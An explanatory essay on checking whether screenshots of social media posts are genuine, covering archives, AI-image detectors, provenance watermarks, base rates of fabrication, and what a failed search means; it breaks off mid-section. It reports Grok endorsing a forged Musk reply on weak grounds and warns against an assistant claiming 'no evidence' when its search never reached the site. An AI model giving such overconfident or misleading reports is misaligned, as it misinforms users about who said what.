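Politwoops, run by the news organisation ProPublica, used to be a better tool than a general archive for finding American politicians' deleted tweets. It tracked the Twitter accounts of elected officials and candidates and published the tweets they deleted. Bradford and Nelson (2022) point out in *Did They Really Tweet That?* that an entry showed both that the account had posted the tweet and that somebody had deliberately removed it. Fact-checkers also used Politwoops to check whether a tweet was fake. When a fake Fourth of July tweet attributed to Congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene circulated in 2022, FactCheck.org checked her official account and Politwoops before concluding that she hadn't posted it.

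Politwoops depended on Twitter's API, which lets outside software request posts. Twitter announced in February 2023 that it would end free access, and Zaki and colleagues report that Politwoops has not operated since that year. An assistant that sends a user there to check a recent post is giving outdated advice.

Fact-checks can partly replace an archive, because fact-checkers cover fake posts attributed to well-known politicians. Bradford and Nelson searched for Snopes articles by entering the text of the tweets those articles checked. Snopes' own search box put the right article first 53% of the time, compared with 87% for Google restricted to Snopes' site. A general search engine may therefore find a fact-check that the publisher's own search misses.

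X also became harder to archive. For a few days in mid-2023, nobody could view a post without logging in. X soon reopened individual posts, but according to Archive Team, a volunteer group that saves endangered websites, account timelines and threads still require a login. Archiving software usually has no account to log in with. *Exploring the Different Generations of Twitter/X's Tweet UI* (2025), a post on the blog of Old Dominion's WS-DL group, shows captures made since July 2023 in which the main post appears without its replies.

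The fake Musk post was presented as a reply to a post by Stephen Miller. An archived copy of Miller's post would probably have shown no replies, genuine or fake. To find a real reply by Musk, a searcher would have needed an archived copy of the reply's own URL.

In May 2024 Twitter's addresses changed from twitter.com to x.com, and archiving got worse. WS-DL followed captures of the first public tweet, posted by Jack Dorsey in 2006. After the change, captures under the old domain failed to show the text, and captures under the new one led to a notice that the page was "unavailable for archiving". The text reappeared in captures from the second half of 2024, disappeared again in early 2025, and came back in one from April 2025. Of the 24 screenshots that Zaki and colleagues collected after the change, two had usable captures, five had captures that would not display, and 17 had none. A searcher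 should query both domains, because captures are indexed by address.

Archive Team's page on Twitter, in a copy from July 2026, lists what still works. These are the main public services:

| Service | Can it save a post from X? | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Wayback Machine | Only through a mirror, another site that copies posts from X | The capture shows what the mirror displayed |
| archive.today | Yes | Its operator appears to have altered stored pages |
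| Ghostarchive | Yes, using its own X account | It can save only what that account can see |

Older captures remain in the Wayback Machine, so the Old Dominion method is still useful for tweets from before 2024. For a post from last week, a searcher may have to rely on archive.today, which has its own serious problem.

### When an archived copy misleads

*English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content* (Mitchsavl, 2026) reports that in January 2026, archive.today began using its visitors' browsers to flood a small blog with traffic. While Wikipedia's editors were discussing what to do, evidence emerged that the archive's operator had also changed some stored pages, replacing one of the operator's aliases with the blogger's name. English Wikipedia, which had cited the archive almost 700,000 times, decided to remove the links. heise online's *Hundreds of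 thousands of links* reports that the changes appear to have been a deliberate attempt to discredit the blogger.

One editor objected that this was a single case in unusual circumstances. That is a reason not to dismiss every copy on archive.today, and most posts have nothing to do with its operator's quarrels. But an archive that has swapped one name for another cannot be relied on as evidence of who wrote something. If a post matters, an archive.today copy needs corroboration from a second archive or from reliable reporting based on the original.

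An archive can display a page incorrectly even if nobody has tampered with it. A web page consists of many files, which the archive reassembles each time someone opens a capture. If a file is missing, the Wayback Machine substitutes the version closest in time. *Right HTML, Wrong JSON* (2023) describes captures of CNN's home page that displayed the same top story even though they were spread over almost ten months. Archived Twitter account pages can mix material from different dates in the same way. *Caching HTTP 404 Responses Eliminates Unnecessary Archival Replay Requests* (2022) adds that missing data files make newer Twitter pages difficult to display.

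These faults are unlikely to make a fake post look genuine, because the mismatched pieces still came from the original site, but they can mislead a reader about when a post was visible or which posts appeared together. The date on a capture of a profile page may not apply to everything on it, so a capture of the individual post is safer.

An archived copy can also lack things that were on the original page. WS-DL found a March 2023 capture of a tweet that omitted its community note, a correction written by users. In another case, the Wayback Machine had rebuilt a tweet from stored data rather than the page itself. If a screenshot shows a note or a row of buttons that the archived copy lacks, that difference alone isn't evidence of forgery.

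Embedded tweets have a different weakness. A news site that embeds a tweet stores the tweet's text, author, date and address in its own page. A script from Twitter then replaces this with an official version. If the author has deleted the tweet, the script leaves the stored text alone, so readers can still see it. Marks's *Twitter Edits You* describes a 2022 change to this behaviour, and Judis's *How to prerender Tweets without using the official Twitter APIs* notes that Twitter soon reversed it.

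Jones and Nelson (2021), in *Embedded Tweets From @realDonaldTrump*, used Nelson's tweets to show how this could be exploited. When they changed the stored text of a live tweet, the script restored the correct wording. When they deleted the tweet, the false wording stayed on the page with nothing to mark it as false. An embed of a tweet that had never existed looked the same as the altered embed of the deleted tweet.

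An embed of a deleted tweet is only as trustworthy as the site that published it. A major newspaper is unlikely to have invented one, but an unknown blog might have. An embed is still useful because it includes the tweet's full address, which the screenshot lacks. The searcher can look up that address in an archive and decode the tweet ID it contains to check whether it fits the date on the screenshot.

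### Telling the original from a copy

Archives save fakes as readily as genuine posts. A search for the Musk forgery could turn up an archived copy of the satirical account's post, and a careless assistant might report that it had found "an archived copy of the tweet". Farris and Nelson reproduce a similar case, an archive.today capture of a post by @unusual_whales. That post contains a screenshot of two other posts, one under Musk's name. The capture is good evidence that @unusual_whales shared the screenshot, but it is no better evidence than the screenshot itself that Musk wrote the post shown in it.

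A reader can usually catch the mistake by checking the original address, which the archive displays with the capture. The address should contain the handle of the alleged author, not of somebody who shared the image, and the post ID should decode to the time shown on the post, allowing for time zones. The words should also be part of the page's text. If a reader can't select them, or they don't appear in the source code, they are probably inside a picture. The mirror that the Wayback Machine can save keeps the handle in its address but shows the post as an image. A capture of it has no selectable text even when the post is genuine, so it needs other evidence.

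The handle on an archived post needs a close look because the account may belong to an impostor. Bradford and Nelson describe what happened after a Utah Jazz fan argued with the basketball player Russell Westbrook. People quickly found the fan's Twitter account. He made it private, and then it disappeared. Impostors set up accounts in his name, and one with a handle almost indistinguishable from his posted a series of offensive tweets before it too disappeared. Most people who engaged with the tweets believed they were his. Nelson cleared him by going through archived pages of the different accounts. Anyone who stopped at the first archived copy would have found real tweets from an impostor's account.

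## What the image file and its origin data reveal

When the archives turn up nothing, an investigator can still examine the image for visible mistakes, run the file through detection software, and check it for a signed record or hidden watermark that shows where it came from. Any of these checks can expose a fake, but none can show that the named account published the post.

### Visible mistakes

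Comparing a screenshot with a genuine post from the same platform is difficult because genuine posts don't all look alike. Farris and Nelson built 16 separate programs to collect sample screenshots from four platforms, since each platform has a web and a mobile version, and each version has a light and a dark mode. Language settings change the date format, and until early 2023 people could read Twitter through independent apps with their own fonts and layouts.

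Even a single screenshot can look inconsistent. Farris and Nelson reproduce a 2020 exchange between Musk and the AI researcher Yann LeCun in which the first post has a full date and the label "Twitter for iPhone", while the replies below it show only "5m" and "3m", meaning five and three minutes ago. Twitter displayed threads this way, but a suspicious reader might think somebody had spliced two images together.

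The interface in a screenshot is a poor guide to a post's age, because platforms show old posts in their current design. A genuine tweet from 2015 looks modern in a screenshot taken last week. An outdated interface on a recent post is more suspicious. Twitter dropped labels such as "Twitter for iPhone" in late 2022, so a post dated 2025 shouldn't have one. Hard limits are even better clues. Ordinary tweets were limited to 140 characters until late 2017, so something is wrong with a 200-character tweet dated 2014, unless a browser's translation feature lengthened a shorter post in another language.

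Most visible faults have an innocent explanation, and a careful forger can avoid them:

| Apparent fault | Innocent explanation | How a forger avoids it |
|---|---|---|
| Odd font or spacing | Independent app, or enlarged text | Edits the platform's own page |
| Unusual date format | Language or region settings | Copies the format of a real post |
| Wrong interface for the date | Later capture, or an outdated app | Starts from a post of the right period |
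| More likes than views | The counts updated at different times | Types in plausible figures |
| Missing handle, date or buttons | Somebody cropped the image | Crops out whatever looks wrong |
| Colours unlike the live post | Dark mode | Starts from a dark-mode post |

Many apps resave images as JPEG files. This recompression discards fine detail and leaves smudges around sharp edges, which affects text because letters are almost all sharp edges. It can make genuine text look pasted on, and it can also blur the seam around text that somebody did paste on.

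A contradiction with no innocent explanation is worth telling the user about. A clean image is very weak evidence that a screenshot is real, because a careful fake is about as likely to look clean, which makes the likelihood ratio close to 1. Image models have made clean fakes easier to produce. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of sources up to October 2026, describes how reporters at two Chinese news outlets tested these tools in April on notices, identity documents and chat screenshots. Some models can now also search the web before they draw, so a correct logo or an accurate background detail is weak evidence that a screenshot is genuine.

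### How well detectors work

According to Farris and Nelson, Parikh and colleagues built an early tool that ignored a screenshot's appearance and instead read its name, handle, text and time, requested the matching tweet from Twitter's API, and compared the two. They reported 83.33% accuracy and a dataset of 100 screenshots. No whole number of correct answers out of 100 gives that figure, so they may have tested only part of the set. The tool could not check a screenshot for edits if the tweet was no longer live, which is when a user most needs help. Like Politwoops, it also depended on Twitter's API, which is no longer free.

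Newer detectors look for traces of AI generation in the pixels. *TextFake* (Zhang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 of them, along with three general AI models, on 20,000 images full of text. Half were real, and of those about 80% were screenshots and the rest were photographs and scans of paper. Four image generators produced the other half from prompts that matched the real images in topic and type. No detector or model exceeded 80% accuracy overall. The table shows results for the best specialised detector, GAPL, and the three general models.

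| Detector | Real images it passed | Fakes it caught | Likelihood ratio if it answers "fake" | Likelihood ratio if it answers "real" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAPL | 82.5% | 76.2% | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.4% | 55.1% | 8.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.8% | 50.9% | 42 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.4% | 37.8% | 15 | 1.6 |

Each ratio is the share of fakes a model called "fake" divided by the share of real images it called "fake". For Claude, that is 50.9% divided by 1.2%, or about 42. Gemini's row is approximate because its two percentages average 74%, while Zhang and colleagues give its overall accuracy as 77.9%.

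The general models rarely labeled a real image fake, so an answer of "fake" was strong evidence, much stronger than an answer of "real". If a user starts at even odds, "fake" from Claude raises the probability that the image is fake to about 98%, while "real" raises the probability that it is real to only about 67%.

Even that 67% is too high for a screenshot of unknown origin, because every fake in the test came from an image generator. A fake made with developer tools contains no trace of AI to detect. All three general models were also about 12 or 13 percentage points less accurate on screenshots than on images of paper.

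In *TextRich*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found much the same imbalance. Their 12,095 images included 1,000 real app screens and 1,000 fakes generated by OpenAI's GPT-Image-2. Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, detected 61% of the fake screens and mislabelled only five real ones as fake. Across the whole set, which also included receipts, tables and posters, the specialised detector NPR reached 89% accuracy, while the other four specialised detectors identified between 8% and 17% of the fakes.

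NPR's score overstates how well it detects fakes. When Wang and colleagues resaved the images as moderately compressed JPEGs, NPR caught almost none of the fakes. The original fakes were PNG files and the real app screens were JPEGs, so NPR may partly have been distinguishing file formats.

Zhang and colleagues avoided that problem by saving every image as a high-quality JPEG first, but heavier compression still reduced GAPL's accuracy from 79% to 57%. Another detector, DFFreq, classified all the heavily compressed images as real. When the researchers added random noise instead, it classified nearly every image as fake. A screenshot from a group chat may have been compressed several times, so published accuracy figures probably overstate how well these tools would work on it.

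Neither study tested genuine screenshots that somebody had partly altered. *So-Fake* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) comes closer, with a benchmark of social media forgeries. Its main test has about 100,000 images in three equal groups: real images from five platforms, wholly AI-generated images, and real images that commercial AI tools had partly altered. The best system, which Huang and colleagues built, put 72% of the images in the right group, but only 51% of the altered ones. Simulated reposting across platforms cut the overall figure to 66%. Most of the images are not screenshots, and the alterations usually replaced a person, animal or object, so the results are weak evidence of how well a system would detect one changed word in a post.

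One of their examples is an altered screenshot of a post in which Mark Zuckerberg appears to announce that a World Cup post by Lionel Messi has become the most liked in Instagram's history. The part of the system that describes what is visible classified the screenshot as real, citing its typical layout and consistent fonts. A second part, which looks for local traces of editing, flagged a tiny area near the left edge. A third part used both reports and correctly classified the image as altered.

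The system's explanation was much worse than its verdict. It described the profile picture, timestamp and engagement figures as coherent and never identified what had changed, so a user could not have checked the verdict. Huang and colleagues chose this example to illustrate their method, so it doesn't show how often the system catches altered posts.

These figures will soon be out of date. *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection* (2026) reports that existing detectors lose accuracy on images from OpenAI's GPT Image 2 and Google's Nano Banana 2. OpenAI has since released GPT Image 2.5, and newer assistants have replaced those that Zhang and colleagues tested.

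Another approach is to certify an image as authentic only if a generator can't closely reproduce it. *Robust and Calibrated Detection of Authentic Multimedia Content* (2025) describes a test of this on about 3,000 varied images from Reddit. With an older generator, 1,116 images passed, but with newer ones only 55 to 79 did. The method is suitably cautious, but it can certify fewer images as generators improve.

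### What Content Credentials certify

A file can also carry a record of its origin. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, maintains a standard for these records, which companies call Content Credentials.

When a participating camera or program saves a file, it attaches a record of how it made or edited the content. The record includes a hash of the content and is signed with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone can use software to recalculate the hash, test the signature, and identify the signer. If somebody edits the image with a program that doesn't support the standard, the check fails. Google Cloud's *Content Credentials* adds that the reader still has to decide whether to trust the file's source.

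A valid credential can show that Google's image model or a particular camera made a file, but not that what the picture depicts is true.

A screenshot normally lacks the original picture's credential, because the phone or computer copies only the colours on the screen into a new file, not the data attached to the picture. OpenAI's *Content provenance* says that editing, converting or sharing a file can also remove the credential. A missing credential is therefore almost no evidence about whether the post in a screenshot is real.

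If a phone did sign its own screenshots, a valid credential would show that the phone captured the image and that nobody had changed the file since. But, as with a hashed forgery, the post on the screen could still be fake. An assistant that reported "verified" without explaining that the credential covers only the capture would mislead the user.

### What SynthID can detect

SynthID is Google's invisible watermark. The image generator changes the pixels too slightly for people to notice, and a matching detector looks for the pattern. Google's *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* states that Google introduced SynthID in 2023 and had since marked more than 20 billion pieces of content. OpenAI puts both SynthID and C2PA data in images from ChatGPT, and *Google is Bringing SynthID and C2PA Verification to Search and Chrome* (Sha, 2026) lists Nvidia, Kakao and ElevenLabs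 among the other companies that use SynthID.

OpenAI points out that the watermark is more likely than metadata to survive a screenshot because it is in the pixels. It may still be lost, and Wu and colleagues cite a 2026 study of MarkNull, a technique for removing watermarks.

If a detector finds SynthID, a participating AI tool very probably made or edited at least part of the image. In July 2026, Google's detector was used to debunk a hoax photograph of a senator in hospital. A screenshot of a post needs more care, because a genuine post may contain an AI-generated picture. The watermark then comes from the picture and is not evidence that the post's text is fake. A watermark could also be present because a user asked a chatbot to sharpen a genuine screenshot. OpenAI describes its own positive result cautiously, saying that the content was "likely processed by an OpenAI tool".

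It therefore makes sense to crop the text and any attached picture and test them separately, although a small crop may give the detector less data. If the text crop carries the watermark, the assistant should ask the user whether anyone has run the screenshot through an AI tool.

A negative result is much weaker evidence, because a forger may have used no image model at all, or one that doesn't add a watermark. OpenAI's checker looks only for OpenAI's signals, and according to its documentation, "not detected" doesn't rule out another company's AI.

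### Built-in checks and labelling laws in late 2026

Several companies now let the public run these checks. Google added SynthID detection to its Gemini app in November 2025. PetaPixel's *You Can Now Ask Google Gemini Whether an Image is AI-Generated* (2025) reported that Google planned to add C2PA checks, which would cover images from other companies' tools. According to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, Gemini can now check Content Credentials on the web and on Android, and will later do so on iPhones. Google has also announced both checks for Search and Chrome. OpenAI has a public page that checks images, audio files and PDFs, and developers can build the same check into their own products.

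An assistant that can run one of these checks should do so and name the signal it looked for. "I found no SynthID watermark" is a narrow claim that can be checked, while "I see no signs of AI" may mean only that the model looked at the picture. GPT-5.4 relied on looking alone in the TextFake test and missed 62% of the fakes.

Laws increasingly require AI companies to supply such signals. Wu and colleagues report that the transparency rules in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026. Companies whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks. The European Commission has also published a voluntary code of practice for marking and labelling AI content. China has required both visible and hidden labels since September 2025, and its rules cover services that distribute synthetic content as well as those that generate it.

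These duties should make watermarks and credentials more common, so checks should find them more often. They will help less with screenshots than with photographs, because a forger who retypes a post in a browser produces no AI content to label. People can also run some image models on their own computers, outside any company's controls.

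## How often shared screenshots are fabricated

If the archives hold nothing and the image shows no signs of editing, the odds that a screenshot is fake stay close to the base rate, so the base rate matters. Nobody appears to have measured it across all shared screenshots, many of which circulate in private groups that researchers can't see. Existing figures come from particular groups of posts and range from almost no fakes to a large majority.

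### The Old Dominion sample

The most relevant count comes from Zaki and colleagues, who collected 400 tweet screenshots that people had shared on Twitter. They classed 272 as real, 69 as fake and 59 as undetermined. The labels refer to whether the named author posted the tweet, so a tweet like Pam Keith's counts as real even though its claim was false.

Excluding the 59 undetermined cases, 69 of 341 screenshots (20%) were fake. If the other labels are right, the true share in this sample is between 17% (69 of 400, if all 59 were genuine) and 32% (128 of 400, if all 59 were fake).

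The fabricated share is probably above 20%, because some fakes were labeled "unknown". WS-DL's *Disinformation Spread on Social Media through Screenshot Sharing* (2022) describes the collection when it held about 200 examples. Zaki labeled a screenshot "real" if he found the post on the live web or in an archive, "fake" if a fact-checking site had debunked it, and "unknown" if neither search found anything. A fake that no fact-checker had looked into was therefore labeled "unknown", which must be common for fakes about obscure people. Some of the unknowns are probably genuine posts that were deleted, since archives hold so few ordinary tweets.

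Zaki doesn't describe selecting the 341 examples at random, so the margin of error for a random sample of that size, about four percentage points either way, may not apply. The team was collecting "both real and fake" examples to develop a detection tool, and the first 200 were mostly political. The 20% figure partly reflects how hard the team looked for fakes.

The proportion of screenshots that are fabricated also depends on whether one counts images or the people who see them. Zaki and colleagues show a fake tweet attributed to US Senator Ted Cruz that spread on three platforms. One copy on Twitter had more than 14,000 retweets, and one on Facebook had more than a thousand shares. That fake counts once in a list of distinct images, but thousands of people could ask an assistant about it.

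A second collection from the same university shows how much the base rate of fabrication depends on which screenshots are counted. Farris and Nelson gathered 16,620 screenshots, nearly all by having software open posts and capture them, so almost none can be fake. An assistant that took its base rate from this collection would accept almost any screenshot as real.

### Posts that people ask Grok to check

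Screenshots that reach an assistant differ from screenshots in general because somebody wanted them checked. The best evidence on what people ask assistants to check comes from *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026), a study of requests to Grok on X in January and February 2026. Wack and Warren took a 10% random sample of replies that tagged Grok and contained a phrase such as "is this true" or "fact-check this", which gave them 47,899 requests about 39,186 posts.

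Wack and Warren then dropped replies and posts that had disappeared, which left 29,294. Grok labelled 19,042 of these either true or false, with 51.4% labelled true. That share falls to 46.9% if one counts requests instead of posts, because posts labelled false attracted more requests each. Of all the posts for which Wack and Warren could recover an answer, Grok labelled 40.0% true, 37.9% false and 20.0% mixed, and declined to label the other 2.1%.

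These are Grok's verdicts, and some of them are wrong. Wack and Warren gave 600 of the cases to Perplexity, a rival AI search tool. When Perplexity could reach a conclusion, it agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones, but both models could be making the same mistakes. Wack and Warren also cite a study by Renault and colleagues in which an earlier version of Grok agreed with professional fact-checkers on only 57.9% of 188 posts. The fact-checkers agreed with each other on 59.3%, so Grok's low agreement may be due as much to the difficulty of the posts as to Grok itself.

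For screenshots, the bigger problem is that few of the requests Grok answered were about quotations. About 90% concerned whether a stated fact was true, another 5% concerned whether an image or video was authentic, and only 4.6% concerned whether somebody had really said or written the quoted words. The overall figure of 51.4% would change by only about five points if those quotations went from all invented to all genuine, so it is almost no guide to how many were real.

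The sample probably also undercounts questions about attribution. The search phrases were "factcheck this", "fact-check this", "is this true" and "is this correct". Someone who doubts a screenshot is at least as likely to ask "is this real?" or "did he actually post this?", which the search would have missed.

Requests to check something are also a minority of the prompts Grok receives. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) analysed 169,137 exchanges from March to May 2025 and classed 17.8% of the prompts as requests for verification. Twice as many were general requests for information. The posts in Wack and Warren's sample were also popular, with a median of 4,394 likes, so their findings may not apply to a screenshot from a parents' group chat.

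Users in the study who doubted a post enough to ask about it were wrong about half the time, according to Grok's assessments, so an assistant shouldn't treat a suspicious question as a sign that the post is false.

### Why fact-check archives mislead

Fact-checking archives look like a natural source for a base rate because they contain many thousands of verdicts. In *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*, Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023) collected 22,349 articles that PolitiFact and Snopes published between January 2016 and August 2022. PolitiFact gave a verdict of true or mostly true in 11% of its articles, and Snopes did so in 29%.

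The gap between 11% and 29% must come mainly from which claims Snopes and PolitiFact choose to check, rather than from Snopes being more lenient. Lee and colleagues found 749 Snopes claims that PolitiFact had also checked. After they allowed for different rating scales and slightly different wording, the two sites contradicted each other on only one.

Other fact-checkers select claims differently. Wack and Warren found that 8% of verdicts in a collection from 39 organisations were "true". Among the organisations with at least 500 checks, the median share was 1.1%. The exception was Wisconsin Watch, which answers readers' questions with a yes or a no and rated 73.7% of claims "true".

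A small calculation shows how strongly selection can distort a rate. Suppose 1,000 screenshots are circulating and 200 of them are fake. Fact-checkers write about 30% of the fakes, because debunking them is useful, and about 2% of the genuine ones. Their archive then holds 60 fakes and 16 genuine screenshots, and 79% of its entries are fake even though only 20% of the screenshots in circulation are. In odds form:

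odds of fake in the archive = odds of fake in circulation × (share of fakes checked ÷ share of genuine ones checked)

Here that is 1/4 × 15, or 15 to 4. Estimating the share of circulating screenshots that are fabricated from an archive would require knowing that factor of 15, but fact-checkers don't record what they decided not to check.

The same distortion affects research that starts from an archive. In *Understanding the Use of Fauxtography on Social Media*, Wang, Tahmasbi and colleagues (2020) matched images on Twitter to images that Snopes had rated. They collected 9,771 tweets with images rated false and 2,183 with images rated true, so 82% were false. That share mostly reflects which images Snopes had chosen to cover, not how often images on Twitter are false. It also isn't a figure for screenshots, because the researchers removed pictures dominated by one background colour, on which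 their matching method fails.

*AMMeBa* (Dufour, Pathak and colleagues, 2024), the largest survey of images in fact-checks, can't show what share of screenshots were fabricated. Trained raters classified the claims in 135,838 English-language fact-checks, but they skipped any claim that the fact-checker hadn't found false or misleading, so screenshots that turned out to be genuine and accurate never entered the data. About 80% of recent claims relied on an image, video or audio clip. Screenshots of social media posts were common enough to get their own category, with a separate label for those that the fact-check described as fake. The survey ended in November 2023 and is now mainly of historical interest.

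It does show that, throughout the period, altered or synthetic pictures were less common than pictures with a false claim about what they showed. Many of the falsely described pictures were unaltered. Some screenshots showed real news articles as they stood before a correction, and an assistant that checks only for forgery would not have flagged them.

Dufour and colleagues found that AI-generated images were rare in their data until spring 2023. They also wrote that image generators typically couldn't produce convincing screenshots, which is no longer true.

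### How often posts disappear

Wack and Warren also tried to retrieve the 39,186 questioned posts in August 2026, between five and eight months after users had asked about them, and 4,495 (11.5%) were gone. That count includes posts that had been removed and posts that the author had deleted or made private.

Tweets in Pew's 2023 sample disappeared faster, with nearly one in five no longer visible after three months. The two samples are hard to compare because Pew followed tweets in general, while the posts Wack and Warren studied had attracted both attention and doubt. Successful accounts may be less likely to close or go private.

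An assistant needs to know how often screenshotted posts disappear, which neither figure quite measures. Some people save a post because they expect it to be deleted, and if they guess at all well, screenshotted posts will disappear more than 11.5% of the time. The rate also depends on a post's age, since one from this morning has had little time to vanish, although an embarrassing post may last only minutes. At any of these rates, posts disappear often enough that a missing one has an ordinary explanation. How much a failed search should change the odds that a screenshot is genuine is a separate calculation.

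Wack and Warren left the missing posts out of their verdict figures, which also leaves some doubt about their main result. Suppose Grok had given true or false verdicts on the missing posts as often as on the others. The share judged true would have been about 45% if every one of those verdicts had been "false", and about 57% if every one had been "true".

### Choosing a reference class

A reference class is the group whose rate one applies to a single case. The available figures would give an assistant very different starting points:

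| Group | What the figure measures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet screenshots shared on Twitter (Zaki and colleagues) | Fabricated, among resolved cases | 20% |
| Posts that users asked Grok about (Wack and Warren) | Judged false by Grok, among true or false verdicts | 49% |
| Snopes articles (Lee and colleagues) | Rated anything other than true or mostly true | 71% |
| PolitiFact articles (Lee and colleagues) | Rated anything other than true or mostly true | 89% |

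Only the first row is about fabrication. The others are mostly about whether claims are true, which is a separate question from whether the named source made them, so an assistant should not use those rows to judge attribution.

For a screenshot of a public post, the Old Dominion range of 17% to 32% is the least bad starting estimate. The width of that range matters less when the other evidence is strong. Suppose an assistant finds something that is six times as likely with a fake as with a genuine post. The probability of a fake rises to 56% from a starting point of 17%, and to 74% from 32%, and the assistant should answer differently in those two cases. If the finding is 100 times as likely with a fake, the results are 95% and 98%. An assistant that wrongly started from PolitiFact's 89% would reach 98% after the weaker finding, and would sound certain on weak evidence.

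The assistant then has to adjust the estimate for what it knows about the particular screenshot. No study measures how large these adjustments should be, so the assistant has to use its judgement. A feature should change the estimate only if it is more or less common among fakes than among genuine posts. The Old Dominion sample leans heavily towards politics, so raising an estimate based on it because a post is political would partly count that feature twice.

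A screenshot's source shifts the odds of fabrication most when it is an account that publishes satire, as in the Musk case, because such accounts exist to publish made-up content. Screenshots that people post of their own tweets are almost always genuine, provided the account really is theirs. WS-DL gives the example of Robert Reich, a former US labor secretary, who shared a screenshot of his own tweet on his Facebook page.

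Forgers often use famous names because readers recognise them. After Musk offered to buy Twitter in April 2022, several fake tweets about the offer circulated under his name, most of them jokes. But people also take far more screenshots of a celebrity's genuine posts, so a famous name may not make a screenshot much more likely to be fake. Fame matters more when the post is old. The blog post *How to check whether you’re looking at a fake tweet* considers an old, previously unknown tweet from somebody whom many people watch closely. For it to be real, the author must have deleted that particular tweet out of thousands, and somebody must have kept a picture of it for years without using it. This is a good argument only when many people were watching the account, as they would a president's but not a dentist's. Forgers also use the names of people who aren't celebrities. Zaki and colleagues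 describe a fake tweet about Covid vaccines that led to the harassment of a Florida doctor.

A screenshot that is exactly what the sharer's side would want gives readers some reason to be wary, but this is weak evidence of fabrication by itself, because people share their opponents' genuine embarrassing posts just as eagerly. WS-DL includes a real tweet from the account of Nikki Haley, the Republican politician. The tweet disappeared soon after a staff error came to light, but a screenshot of it had already gone viral. The evidence is stronger when the post is also badly out of character for its supposed author, as with the fake Kishi tweet.

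These figures don't apply to screenshots of private messages, because the Old Dominion sample contains only tweets and Wack and Warren studied public posts on X. Forging a private message carries less risk of exposure, since strangers can't look it up, but most people who show an assistant a chat are probably asking about a conversation of their own. A user who took part in the conversation can check the screenshot against the app. If the image came from a third party, perhaps during a divorce or a dispute at work, that person has an interest in the outcome, and there is no reliable estimate of how often such images are fabricated. An assistant should say so rather than apply the 20% figure.

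### The objection that group rates are unfair

One might object that a screenshot shouldn't be judged by what other people have forged. The person in the image either wrote the post or didn't, and the record of 400 unrelated tweets doesn't affect which. Judges and juries are uneasy about convicting people on statistics alone for a similar reason.

This objection is partly wrong, because an assistant that ignores base rates still has a starting assumption, but one that nobody can inspect. Grok cited Musk's habit of deleting controversial posts as a reason to believe the screenshot of his reply to Miller. That was also a rough base rate, taken from Musk's other posts, and Grok never compared it with how often people forge posts in his name.

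The objection is much stronger against using a base rate as a verdict. An assistant that answered "real" for all 341 resolved screenshots in the Old Dominion sample would have been right 80% of the time, but it would have detected no fakes. In 69 cases, it would have falsely told users that someone wrote the words shown. An assistant that always answered "fake" would have wrongly dismissed 272 genuine posts. Anyone harmed by one of these errors could fairly complain that the assistant had never considered their case.

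An assistant does better to use a base rate to decide how much specific evidence it needs before answering. If about one in five such screenshots is fake, it shouldn't tell a user that the named person wrote the post just because the screenshot looks plausible, or call it a forgery just because the link is missing.

When estimating how likely a screenshot is to be fabricated, an assistant should use rates based on the image and its route, such as whether it came from a satire account, because these concern how the screenshot was made. Using rates based on the named person's party, nationality or religion amounts to assuming that people of that kind say that kind of thing. Forgers rely on the same assumption, because a fake works best when it matches what readers already believe about its target. A person's own verified posts are fairer evidence, although a competent forger will have read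 them and can imitate them.

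## What it means when no trace of a post is found

A failed search for a post is evidence that the post isn't genuine, and the evidence is stronger the more likely the search was to find the post if it was genuine. Some people conclude from any failed search that the post is fake, while others disregard the search because the author could have deleted the post. Both reactions can be badly wrong.

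### How much a failed search counts

The LessWrong post *absence of evidence is not evidence of absence as a limit* compares a missing bus with a missing confession. If a bus should come every ten minutes and none has come in half an hour, the buses probably aren't running. If a suspect hasn't confessed, that is only weak evidence of innocence, because guilty suspects often stay silent too. Seeing no bus after one minute would also be weak evidence, because that often happens when buses are running.

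For a screenshot, let c be the chance that a particular search would find the post if it were genuine. The search misses a genuine post with probability 1 − c. It misses an invented one almost every time, because there is nothing to find. The likelihood ratio in favour of fabrication is therefore:

likelihood ratio = 1 ÷ (1 − c)

If a search would find half of all genuine posts, an empty result is twice as likely when the post is fake as when it is genuine. If the search would find 90% of them, an empty result is ten times as likely. If it could not have found the post at all, an empty result is equally likely in both cases and isn't evidence either way. These ratios assume that somebody invented the whole post. If a forger changed a few words of a real one, the search may find the original, which is much stronger evidence of forgery than an empty result.

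All this seems to contradict the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, traces the slogan to a dispute among geologists in the 1890s. Henry Howorth suggested that Danish pirates, not glaciers, brought some out-of-place boulders to England. If a glacier had brought them, he asked, where was the ridge of debris it should have left? Thomas Sheppard answered with the slogan, which he credited to another geologist, Dugald Bell. Two years later Bell himself argued from missing evidence. He denied that the sea had once covered the land, because it would have left traces all over the country and there were hardly any. The two positions are consistent if a vanished sea leaves far more traces than a vanished glacier.

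The philosopher Elliott Sober gave the formal version in a 2009 paper. His main example was fossils of a form intermediate between two living species. Finding one would support the idea that the species share an ancestor, so failing to find one must count against it, at least slightly. Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, a reply to Sober, calls the proof "wonderfully simple". But few animals leave fossils, so failing to find one is very weak evidence against a shared ancestor. Sober thought the slogan survives because people treat a tiny effect as no effect.

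None of this applies if no search took place. Strevens sets aside the case of an expedition whose truck broke down on the way to the site. *Zvi's Law of No Evidence* similarly points out that "no evidence" of Bigfoot could mean that explorers looked and found nothing or that nobody looked. If an assistant's search tool reached only X's login page, the assistant hasn't searched X, and reporting that it found no evidence of the post would mislead the user.

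### Worked figures

Take a screenshot with a 20% chance of being fabricated, so that the odds of a fake are 1 to 4.

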